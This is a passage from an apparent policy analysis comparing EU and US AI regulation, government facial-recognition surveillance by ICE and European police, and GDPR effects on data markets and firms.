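The Omnibus gave machinery a larger concession by removing it from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes a narrower definition of "safety component", which means fewer AI systems in products will count as high-risk.

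The duties on general-purpose models are another reason to doubt that the delay was unavoidable. They began on schedule although the Commission had not requested standards for them, and companies use a code of practice instead. The Commission could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, where, according to the Omnibus, the alternatives to standards were late too. Still, only a few companies make the largest general-purpose models, while the high-risk duties will apply to many small firms, which probably need a ready-made procedure more.

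Other parts of the Omnibus do not look like a retreat. It added the ban on sexual images, strengthened the AI Office and left nearly all the transparency duties on schedule. The late standards are a good reason for a delay, but they do not explain the permanent cuts. It is harder to tell how much of this came from industry pressure, because the Omnibus does not identify the stakeholders. Late standards and industry pressure also overlap as explanations if, as Smuha and Yeung observe, industry dominates the bodies that write the standards. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, the official explanation will be much less believable.

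### American enforcement without a general AI law

American authorities can act against AI companies under laws that long predate chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They could sue without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI law or a standards body to finish its work, but ChatGPT had already reached the public.

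The federal government also prefers older laws. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said of new AI legislation, "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Many state officials want more, and in September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*).

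States have meanwhile passed their own AI-related laws. S&P Global reports a count of 145 in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. Most apply to one use in one state, so it is easy to overestimate their protection from the count alone. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes states giving up on broad laws, such as those that would hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them. Newer bills are narrower, covering matters such as how chatbots talk to children.

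California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws meant to prevent the most advanced AI models from causing a catastrophe. California's has been in force since January 2026. The other two take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

### The executive order against state laws

Congress can override state law by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so with powers Congress has given it, but a president cannot do so by order alone. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore directs federal departments to pressure the states in other ways.

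The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and then refer them to the task force (Morrison Foerster, 2025). States with such laws would lose money from a federal broadband programme, and other agencies were to consider attaching conditions to their own grants. The White House said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

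The funding threat is potentially large. The broadband programme has $42.45 billion, about $21 billion of which was left over after states planned their networks. According to Lawfare, the administration's theory is that federal officials may consider a state's AI policy when judging whether its spending plans are in the public interest. That is a strained reading of a law about internet access, and the order limits the threat to what federal law allows.

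So far the administration has done little to carry out the threat. It postponed the guidance, due in March, on which states would lose money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September, Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that further guidance was still not imminent. The Commerce Department also missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

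The Justice Department has been more active. In April it moved to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. This was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity. A victory on that ground would have posed little threat to state laws on catastrophic risk, for example, which contain no such exemption.

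Colorado replaced the law in May, before a court could decide the case, with a weaker one based mainly on notifying people. The federal government may have influenced this, but Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) mentions that state legislators were already trying to amend the law before xAI sued.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no authority to override state law.

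Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The EU had adopted its own ban the month before. Opposing Minnesota's law seems inconsistent with the White House's promise to spare laws that protect consumers and children.

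The order did not stop states from legislating. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. The order may still have discouraged or weakened particular laws, which a count of bills would not show.

### Preemption in Congress and the midterms

Only Congress can settle the matter, and so far it has not. In March the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override stricter state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill. It would have required large developers to deal with catastrophic risks and disclose them. In exchange, it would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year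 preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that members of both parties criticised the bill and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block fewer state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that it would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and agencies that use AI, and protect minors.

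On 19 November Trahan proposed a larger change, called floor preemption, in which federal law would set a minimum for the whole country and states could keep stricter rules. If federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a thirty-day one. The hard part would be deciding which of two differently designed laws protects people more. The AI Act gives member states less freedom, since they generally may not add their own restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly allows it, as it does for rules that protect workers.

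The November midterms made this version more likely to pass Congress, but perhaps no more likely to become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says Democrats will control both chambers from January and expects the patchwork of state laws to survive. President Trump could still veto any bill, and Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that this threat should push Congress towards light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a strict bill would need many Republican votes. If neither side gives way, the states will keep writing most of the AI-specific rules.

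### Adopted, applicable and enforced

| Provision | Adopted | Applicable in December 2026 | Actually enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: the eight original bans | 2024 | Yes, since February 2025 | Penalties possible since August 2025; use unclear |
| EU: ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | 2026 | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Too recent to tell |
| EU: transparency duties | 2024 | Yes, since August 2026 | Penalties possible; use unclear |
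| EU: duties on general-purpose models | 2024 | Yes, since August 2025 | Fines possible since August 2026; use unclear |
| EU: high-risk duties, listed uses | 2024, postponed in 2026 | No, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| EU: high-risk duties, AI in products | 2024, postponed in 2026 | No, from 2 August 2028 | No |
| EU: GDPR | 2016 | Yes, since 2018 | Yes, more than 2,500 fines |
| US: comprehensive federal AI law | No | No | No |
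| US: older consumer-protection laws | Yes, long before chatbots | Yes | Yes, including eight pending state lawsuits against OpenAI |
| US: state laws on the most advanced models | California, New York, Illinois | California only; the others from January 2027 | Unclear |
| US: Colorado's 2024 law | Yes, replaced in May 2026 | Never applied in its original form | No |
| US: order against state AI laws | Signed in December 2025; not a statute | Binds federal agencies, not states | Partly, through court filings; funding threat unresolved |

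The EU has adopted a single statute that covers AI uses from hiring to policing in 27 countries, while the United States has no comparable federal law. The difference in the rules that apply today is smaller, because the duties for high-risk systems, which make up the largest part of the EU statute, do not apply yet. A bank in Frankfurt or Boston can currently buy a new credit-scoring program from a maker that has met none of those duties.

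The gap is probably even narrower in enforcement, though the evidence is thinner. It is unclear how often authorities have used the AI Act's penalties, and some may have been unable to because member states were late in setting up those penalties. The clearest enforcement relies on older laws, the GDPR in Europe and consumer protection law in the United States.

Some of the gap still remains. The EU already bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, with narrow exceptions, while no federal AI law in the United States forbids it. The GDPR also gives European authorities a general power over personal data that American federal agencies lack. If the EU keeps to its new timetable, the gap between the laws in force will widen again in December 2027, unless Congress passes a strong federal law first.

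## State surveillance with facial recognition and linked databases

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned most live facial recognition by European police. The United States has no federal statute on police use of the technology, and its immigration officers use their phones to scan people's faces. In practice, Europe and the United States differ in who may take a scan, which database it goes to, who has to approve it, how long the government keeps the photograph, and what the person can do about a false match.

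### A scan on an American street

Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app sends a photograph of a person's face to the Traveler Verification Service, a system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) normally uses to check travellers. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. If there is a match, the officer sees the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to the user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

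No judge approves the scan, and the person being scanned cannot refuse it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both agencies, keeps the photograph for 15 years, even if it shows an American citizen or matches nobody. An ICE official told a conference that officers had used the app more than 200,000 times, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*.

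Congress authorised the border system to track noncitizens entering and leaving the country. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*, CBP limited how long it kept the data and let citizens opt out. The Mobile Fortify app searches the same system without those protections. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, citing WIRED, reports that DHS approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing its department-wide limits on facial recognition. DHS could make these changes without a vote in Congress.

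### What happens after a false match

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. It reports a match when the similarity passes a chosen threshold. Lookalikes become more likely as the database grows:

expected false matches per scan = number of faces in the database × false-match rate

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. About one scan in five million would produce a false match against a list of 200 airline passengers, compared with about one in five against 200 million images. Real rates depend on the software and the threshold, but searching a national database from a phone is much harder than checking passengers at a gate. Errors are also more frequent for women and people of colour, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025).

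During a 2025 raid in Oregon, ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, returned two different names for the same woman, and both were wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports this from a CBP official's testimony. It also reports that ICE had told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" answer about immigration status and should be trusted over a birth certificate. If officers follow that policy, a wrongly matched citizen may be unable to correct the mistake on the spot, even with a birth certificate.

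It is also unclear how to appeal. DHS rates Mobile Fortify as "high-impact", the federal label for AI that can be a principal basis for decisions with legal effects. In January 2026 officers were already using the app, although its impact assessment, monitoring and appeal process were unfinished. The White House budget office had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April. DHS did not update its public list until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. By then it had generally filled in the missing entries, but it had also deleted everything about the safeguards for ICE's licence-plate reader and moved that tool back to "pilot" status, which the rules largely exempt.

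The courts have been a stronger check. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that in February a judge found a group of arrests in Oregon unlawful and barred ICE agents there from making arrests without warrants. *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in October another judge barred federal agents in and around Los Angeles from stopping people merely because they look Latino. The judge cited a "mountain of evidence" that agents were not following the law, and the government has appealed. Both rulings restrict whom agents may stop or arrest, but an agent who has a lawful reason for a stop can still scan the person's face.

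### Giving the app to local police

ICE also plans to let local police scan faces with an app called the ICE Task Force Module. It is meant for officers whose agencies have signed agreements to enforce immigration law on ICE's behalf. 404 Media counted 1,220 such agencies in 32 states. The app compares a face with more than 250 million federal records, and the officer then sees an instruction either not to detain the person for ICE or to contact ICE with a reference code.

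ICE's privacy office approved the app in September 2025 in a ten-page document, described in Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Each photograph carries the location of the encounter, and DHS keeps it for 15 years. People receive no privacy notice. The office did not require a separate assessment because it decided that existing ones, including those for the border system, covered the new use. It also acknowledged that officers would not know a person's citizenship before scanning them.

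It is unclear how many police officers have the app. The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, says this date suggests that police already use the app, but 404 Media is more cautious. A similar app appeared in Google's app store in November 2025 and disappeared soon afterwards.

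A scan can also reveal who attends protests. At a congressional hearing in June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged that the department had used facial recognition to identify people at a protest in New Jersey who had also been at protests in Oregon. The administration denies that it keeps a database of protesters, but a searchable archive of faces with times and places could be used to compile one later.

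States can limit some of this surveillance. Illinois and California forbid their police to sign these agreements with ICE, and Maine has restricted facial recognition by its own officials since 2021. But a state generally cannot stop federal officers from using a federal app such as Mobile Fortify within its borders.

### ELITE and the linking of records

Mobile Fortify identifies a person an officer has already encountered. ELITE, an app made by the American data-analysis company Palantir, helps officers decide where to look. It combines government records, data from brokers and material from the open internet. It maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each one and scores how likely the person's address is to be current.

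DHS describes ELITE as a tool for cleaning up address data and says it is not high-impact, which exempts it from the safeguards that Mobile Fortify is supposed to have. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) contrasts this with reporting and sworn testimony that officers also use it to find "target rich" areas. Palantir says that ICE uses ELITE to find particular people, such as those with final deportation orders. But the digital-rights group EFF points to a leaked user guide with instructions for turning off filters and displaying every target in a dataset. Choosing a neighbourhood to raid affects everyone who lives there, so DHS's claim that ELITE is not high-impact is hard to defend.

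*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes standard on deportation officers' phones. One officer hired during ICE's recent expansion said new recruits could open it before their background checks were complete. A privacy assessment would have required the agency to write down who could see the data and why, though it would not by itself have prevented this early access.

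Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, provides the clearest evidence of how hard linked data is to control. In December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain details about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January the officials sent ICE data on millions of people, including some living in the country legally. ICE passed that data to Palantir, according to the NPR story *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (WRVO, 2026). The judge paused the sharing in May, but health officials then sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, then found a day later that half a dozen users still had copies of the original. An ICE official admitted that the agency could not be sure it had found every version.

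In October, Knutson (2026) reported in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* that ICE had also given Palantir voter data to put into a surveillance tool. Separately, a federal judge struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting state voter rolls to check them against immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.

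US law on linking records requires federal agencies that run a "matching program" to sign a formal agreement, notify the people concerned and, before acting against them, let them verify the information. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of such an agreement for ELITE, and found it uncertain whether ELITE legally counts as a matching program. If it does not, the main US safeguard against linking databases does not apply to one of the government's most powerful tools for linking them.

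### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

Some of the information these systems use is for sale. A weather app, for example, may pass a phone's location to an advertising firm, which sells it to a broker, which sells access to a government contractor. An investigator can then draw a box on a map and see which phones were inside it. A phone's overnight location usually reveals its owner's address.

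The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police need a warrant to demand phone company records that show a phone's movements over at least several days. Agencies have argued that they don't need one to buy location data, because the seller hands it over willingly and anyone else could buy it. In 2023 the inspector general of DHS found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought phone-location data without following their own privacy rules.

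On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had asked Google which phones had been near the scene. The Court held that obtaining this data was a search because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains. Police will therefore generally need a warrant for such data, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*.

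The police in *Chatrie* demanded the data rather than buying it. Opponents of government purchases can now argue that the privacy interest is in the location itself, so how the police got the data should not matter. The government can answer that no one compelled the broker to sell. I would not treat the question as settled until a court rules on a purchase.

Congress could settle sooner whether government agencies need a court order to buy data. In April 2024 the House passed a bill requiring one, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. Montana passed the first such state law in 2025, but it binds only Montana's own agencies. European police have less to gain from buying data, because EU rules on police data apply however the police obtain it. Those rules largely don't cover intelligence services.

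### The European ban and its exceptions

The European ban applies only when police identify people at a distance, in real time, in a publicly accessible place and for law enforcement. If any of these conditions is missing, the use is usually classed as high-risk rather than forbidden, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Even when all the conditions apply, the Act allows three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in a serious crime listed in the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

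None of the exceptions applies automatically. Suppose police in Antwerp want to use station cameras to find a murder suspect. Belgium must first have passed a law allowing this. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for that particular search from a judge or an independent authority. The search must be limited in time and place. In an emergency, the police can start the search and request approval within 24 hours. The cameras would still scan every passenger, but only to look for the suspect.

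If the system finds him, the police may not arrest him on its output alone. The Act also provides for two trained people to check the match separately, but the EU has postponed this rule along with the others for high-risk systems. National law can also waive the check for police if it would be disproportionate.

This is much stricter than the American procedure, but it may not cover the same activity, because the ban concerns criminal law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that if a country treats missing-person searches as an administrative matter, the GDPR governs them instead. By the same reasoning, the ban might not cover a European immigration officer who scanned a face only to check someone's right to stay, although the officer would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

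Europe is also building large biometric databases. Since October 2025, the EU's Entry/Exit System has collected face images and fingerprints from non-EU visitors on short stays. It does not cover EU citizens, and it generally keeps the data for three years, compared with 15 years for Mobile Fortify.

### Recorded footage and national security

The ban does not cover police use of facial recognition on recorded footage. Under the AI Act, police will have to request approval for this from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and they will not be allowed to search footage indiscriminately, without any link to a crime. They will not need approval when they first try to identify a suspect from evidence such as a shop's camera footage. These rules are among the postponed high-risk duties, so they do not apply yet.

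Police cannot avoid the ban on live facial recognition by adding a short artificial delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the Act does not say how many minutes or hours must pass before footage counts as recorded. A search of recorded footage the morning after a demonstration could identify the same people as a live search.

The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, even when a private company runs them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live identification in public places. National governments wanted exceptions for police and an exemption for security, and they got both in the compromise of December 2023. In 2025 Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported from internal documents that France had led the campaign for the security exemption.

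This partly supports Mei and Sag's prediction that European protections would give way where governments see a threat to order. Governments protected their own freedom of action, but they accepted a ban whose exceptions require judicial approval, which is more than Congress has imposed on federal agents.

### Hungary, France and Germany

Hungary was the first serious test of the ban. In March 2025, a month after it took effect, Viktor Orbán's government passed a law that allowed police to prohibit Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Marchers risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

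Hungarian police would almost certainly break the AI Act if they identified marchers live, because an offence punishable by a small fine cannot qualify for the Act's exception for serious crimes. The ban on live identification does not cover identifying marchers afterwards from recordings, and the Act's duties for recorded footage had not yet taken effect. Civil liberties groups argued that the police system was fast enough to count as live and asked the European Commission to take action.

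In June 2025 well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest, by the organisers' estimate, and the police later said they would not fine them. Prosecutors did charge the city's mayor, who could be identified without facial recognition, over organising the march. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the AI Act did, because it is difficult to fine 100,000 people. A small protest in a provincial town would not have that protection.

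France has been more restrained about facial recognition than about cameras in general. Its law for the 2024 Olympics allowed software to watch for events such as abandoned bags, dangerous crowds or people entering a closed area, but forbade facial recognition. An official evaluation found that the software detected intrusions fairly well but was poor at spotting abandoned objects. The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament extended it, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension on procedural grounds. The government then included a new extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Games, bringing a temporary measure closer to becoming a regular part of French policing.

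In Germany the main restraint is the constitution. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that police may combine and analyse large stores of data, but that the laws allowing this in Hesse and Hamburg set conditions that were too loose. Linking records can reveal things about people that no single record shows, so police need a stronger reason to link them than they needed to collect each one. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse, which used Palantir software for the analysis, until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

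Hesse kept using Palantir's software after changing its law. Bavaria also uses Palantir, and a civil rights group challenged the state's law in the constitutional court in 2025. Baden-Württemberg bought a licence before its parliament had passed a law allowing police to use the software. German police therefore still use this kind of analysis, but state parliaments have had to say publicly when they may do so. In the United States, ICE did not need a new statute to give ELITE to its officers.

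### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no such ban. Police park vans with cameras in busy streets and compare every passing face with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts. They have relied on their general common-law powers and on data protection and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its officers had too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where they put the cameras, but the court did not forbid the technology.

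London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025. The scans produced 2,077 alerts, and officers made 962 arrests, or roughly one for every 3,300 faces. Ten alerts were false, about one in 200. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure a difference in accuracy between racial groups.

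In 2024, a false facial recognition match led police in London to stop Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime. They held him for nearly half an hour although he showed them identity documents, and he later sued.

Police in London scan far more people than ICE does with Mobile Fortify, but they keep much less data. If a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system deletes its biometric data immediately. Which system looks more intrusive therefore depends on whether one compares the number of scans or the data retained. In December 2025 the British government began consulting on a dedicated facial recognition law, and a month later it announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

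| | ICE's Mobile Fortify | Live police identification under the AI Act | Live facial recognition in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may scan | Immigration officers | Police, if national law allows one of three exceptions | Police |
| Compared with | About 200 million images | Usually one specific target | A watchlist |
| Who approves | No outside authority | A judge or independent authority, for each use | Senior police officers |
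| Photographs or face data of people who match nobody | Kept for 15 years | Depends on national law | Biometric data deleted at once |
| After a false match | Courts; appeal process unfinished in January 2026 | No arrest on the output alone; complaint to a regulator or court | An officer checks the match; complaint or court |

### Clearview AI and unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Its main customers are police and other government agencies. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator rejected the argument that an interest in fighting crime gave the company a legal basis for processing people's biometric data.

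These penalties total about €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU and that European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, arguing that the company was ignoring the fines. The United Kingdom fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine, but in 2025 a higher tribunal agreed with the regulator that British law could apply to the company.

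European law seems to have kept Clearview from selling openly to European police, but it has not removed Europeans' faces from the company's database. ICE signed a contract for Clearview's software in September 2025, so a photograph taken in Rome could in principle help an American officer identify someone in Chicago.

### Measuring surveillance across countries

The best-known attempt to compare countries is the AI Global Surveillance Index, which the political scientist Steven Feldstein published in 2019 through the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. About 51 per cent of advanced democracies did so, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more technology, which probably explains much of the difference.

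The index records whether a country has a technology, not how often the country uses it or against whom, so London's watchlists and China's police cameras both count as facial recognition. A 2022 update, which found such systems in 97 of 179 countries, has the same main weakness. Among newer measures, Freedom House scores internet freedom every year, and V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks experts how closely governments monitor political content on social media. None of these measures shows how many faces a government scans or how long it keeps the scans, which a comparison between the United States and Europe would need.

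### How much comes from law and how much from who governs

Without such data, the best evidence comes from changes within a country. In the United States, the main privacy statutes stayed much the same while the government's behaviour changed a great deal. The border system that once let citizens opt out now identifies people on the street. *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* (Quintin, 2026) reports that ICE's budget nearly tripled, to $28.7 billion in 2025. The shift to street scanning was caused by a new administration with different aims and much more money, not by a new law.

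In Europe too, whether a government uses these tools against protesters or minorities seems to depend mostly on who is in power. Hungary and Germany are both under the AI Act, but only Hungary passed a law to identify people at Pride marches. London has no ban and scans millions of faces, but it deletes nearly all of the biometric data.

Law has more effect on how quickly a government can change its surveillance practices and who can stop it. DHS removed its limits on facial recognition by changing its own policies. A German state that wants to analyse police data more freely has to pass a law and defend it in the constitutional court, and a European police force that wants to search for a suspect with live cameras needs both a national law and approval from another body. These requirements would slow down a government that wanted to abuse the technology, but they would be much less effective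 if it also controlled the parliament and the courts, or could call its purpose national security.

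## How companies collect and trade personal data

The location data that American agencies buy without a warrant comes from a market that companies built mainly for advertising. The same market exists in Europe, where the GDPR restricts it. Economists have found that firms collect less data under the GDPR, but also that fewer new apps appeared and that Google and Facebook strengthened their position against smaller rivals, at least for a while.

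### From a phone to an advertiser, a broker or an AI model

When someone in Ohio opens a free weather app, the app may offer its advertising space in an online auction. The offer usually includes the phone's advertising ID (a number that identifies the device), its location and the name of the app. The auction sends these details to many advertising companies, which have about a tenth of a second to bid. The winner shows its ad, but the losing bidders have received the data too. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that such auctions send out details of the average American's location or online activity 747 times a day, compared with 376 times for the average person in Europe, including the United Kingdom.

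Websites run similar auctions. There, advertising companies recognise people with cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser.

Data brokers get information from advertising auctions, apps that sell it directly, shops and public records. They combine records that share an email address or advertising ID and sell the resulting profiles. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data on American military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a person.

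AI developers get most of their personal data by copying public web pages and by using what people post or type on the developers' own services. In May 2025 Meta began training its models on the public posts of adult users in the EU. Before starting, it gave them a form to object, which it did not offer to most Americans. A court in Cologne refused to stop the training. Objecting is most useful before training, because deleting a post afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it.

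### Where the law interrupts the flow

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and so does each company that later buys the data. The basis for tracking people across websites is normally consent. Garrett Johnson, an economist who studies the law, explains in MSI's *How the GDPR Impacted Firms’ Online Visibility and Revenues* that a person must actively opt in, so a box ticked in advance does not count. A company can sometimes rely instead on a "legitimate interest" if its need for the data outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Those people can object, but the company does not have to ask them first.

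Most American privacy laws let companies collect and sell data until a person opts out. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and a few go further, such as Maryland's, which bans the sale of sensitive data. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company promises not to sell its app users' locations and then does. In 2024 it barred the broker X-Mode from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics. However, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. The federal consumer finance regulator proposed in December 2024 to put many brokers under the stricter rules for credit reports, but withdrew the plan five months later.

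Websites track visitors less under the EU's opt-in rules than under opt-out rules elsewhere. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same 525 popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted the connections to tracking companies. The sites made 50.5 per cent fewer connections for visitors from the EU, represented by Germany and Spain, than for visitors from elsewhere. Tracking was highest in Australia and California, which both use opt-out rules.

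The websites were the same in each country, so the gap cannot come from Europeans preferring more private sites. The gap does depend on how Europeans respond to cookie banners. On 36 of the sites, Yu and colleagues found that ignoring the banner reduced trackers in Germany by 48.5 per cent. Someone who clicks "accept all" loses much of this protection.

Data that people do release can spread widely. In 2024 an American broker gave journalists from netzpolitik.org and Bavarian public radio a free sample of 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany. Millions of people seem unlikely to have given informed consent to that. The GDPR appears to reduce how much data enters the market more reliably than it controls what happens to the data afterwards.

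### How a comparison of firms works

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. They estimate that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26 per cent less data than they would have without it. For example, if a German and an American retailer each stored 100 terabytes before the law and the American one grew to 200, the German one would have grown to 148.

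The figures for the two retailers are invented, but the 26 per cent difference in storage matches what Demirer and colleagues found. They also found that European firms did 15 per cent less computing than comparable American firms. The economists calculate that the European firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data about 20 per cent more expensive on average.

Researchers can partly test such a comparison by checking that the two groups showed similar trends before the law. The estimate of the law's effect may still be too low, because American firms with European customers also have to follow the GDPR.

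### Fewer people in the data, but easier to follow

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023), the study of tracked consumers that Huq cites, applies the same method to one industry. Its data come from a company that places advertisements on travel websites around the world. The company recognises visitors by their cookies and receives no data on those who refuse consent. The number of cookies it recorded on European sites fell by about 12.5 per cent compared with sites in countries without the GDPR. The remaining visitors were 8 per cent more "trackable", meaning that more of them reappeared under the same identifier.

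The two results are connected. A website might have 90 regular visitors who leave their cookies alone and 10 who delete theirs after each of four visits a month. Each of the 10 looks like four different people, so the company counts 130 visitors and can follow 90 of them over time. After the GDPR, the 10 refuse consent instead. The company now counts 90 visitors, almost a third fewer, and can follow all of them, as it could before.

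Aridor and colleagues think something like this explains much of what they saw, because advertisers began to pay more for the remaining visitors. The fall in the company's advertising revenue was not statistically significant, and its predictions of who would buy did not get noticeably worse. So the 12.5 per cent figure probably overstates how many people escaped profiling. The people who refused did gain some privacy, because the company no longer received even fragments of their browsing.

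Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found a fall of similar size in a broader study of more than 1,000 firms. Page views and online sales from EU users, as recorded by the firms' analytics software, fell by about 12 per cent. Part of the fall was lost business, and part came from visitors who still used the sites but refused to be measured.

### Fewer apps and less venture capital

The largest estimated negative effect of the GDPR is on mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

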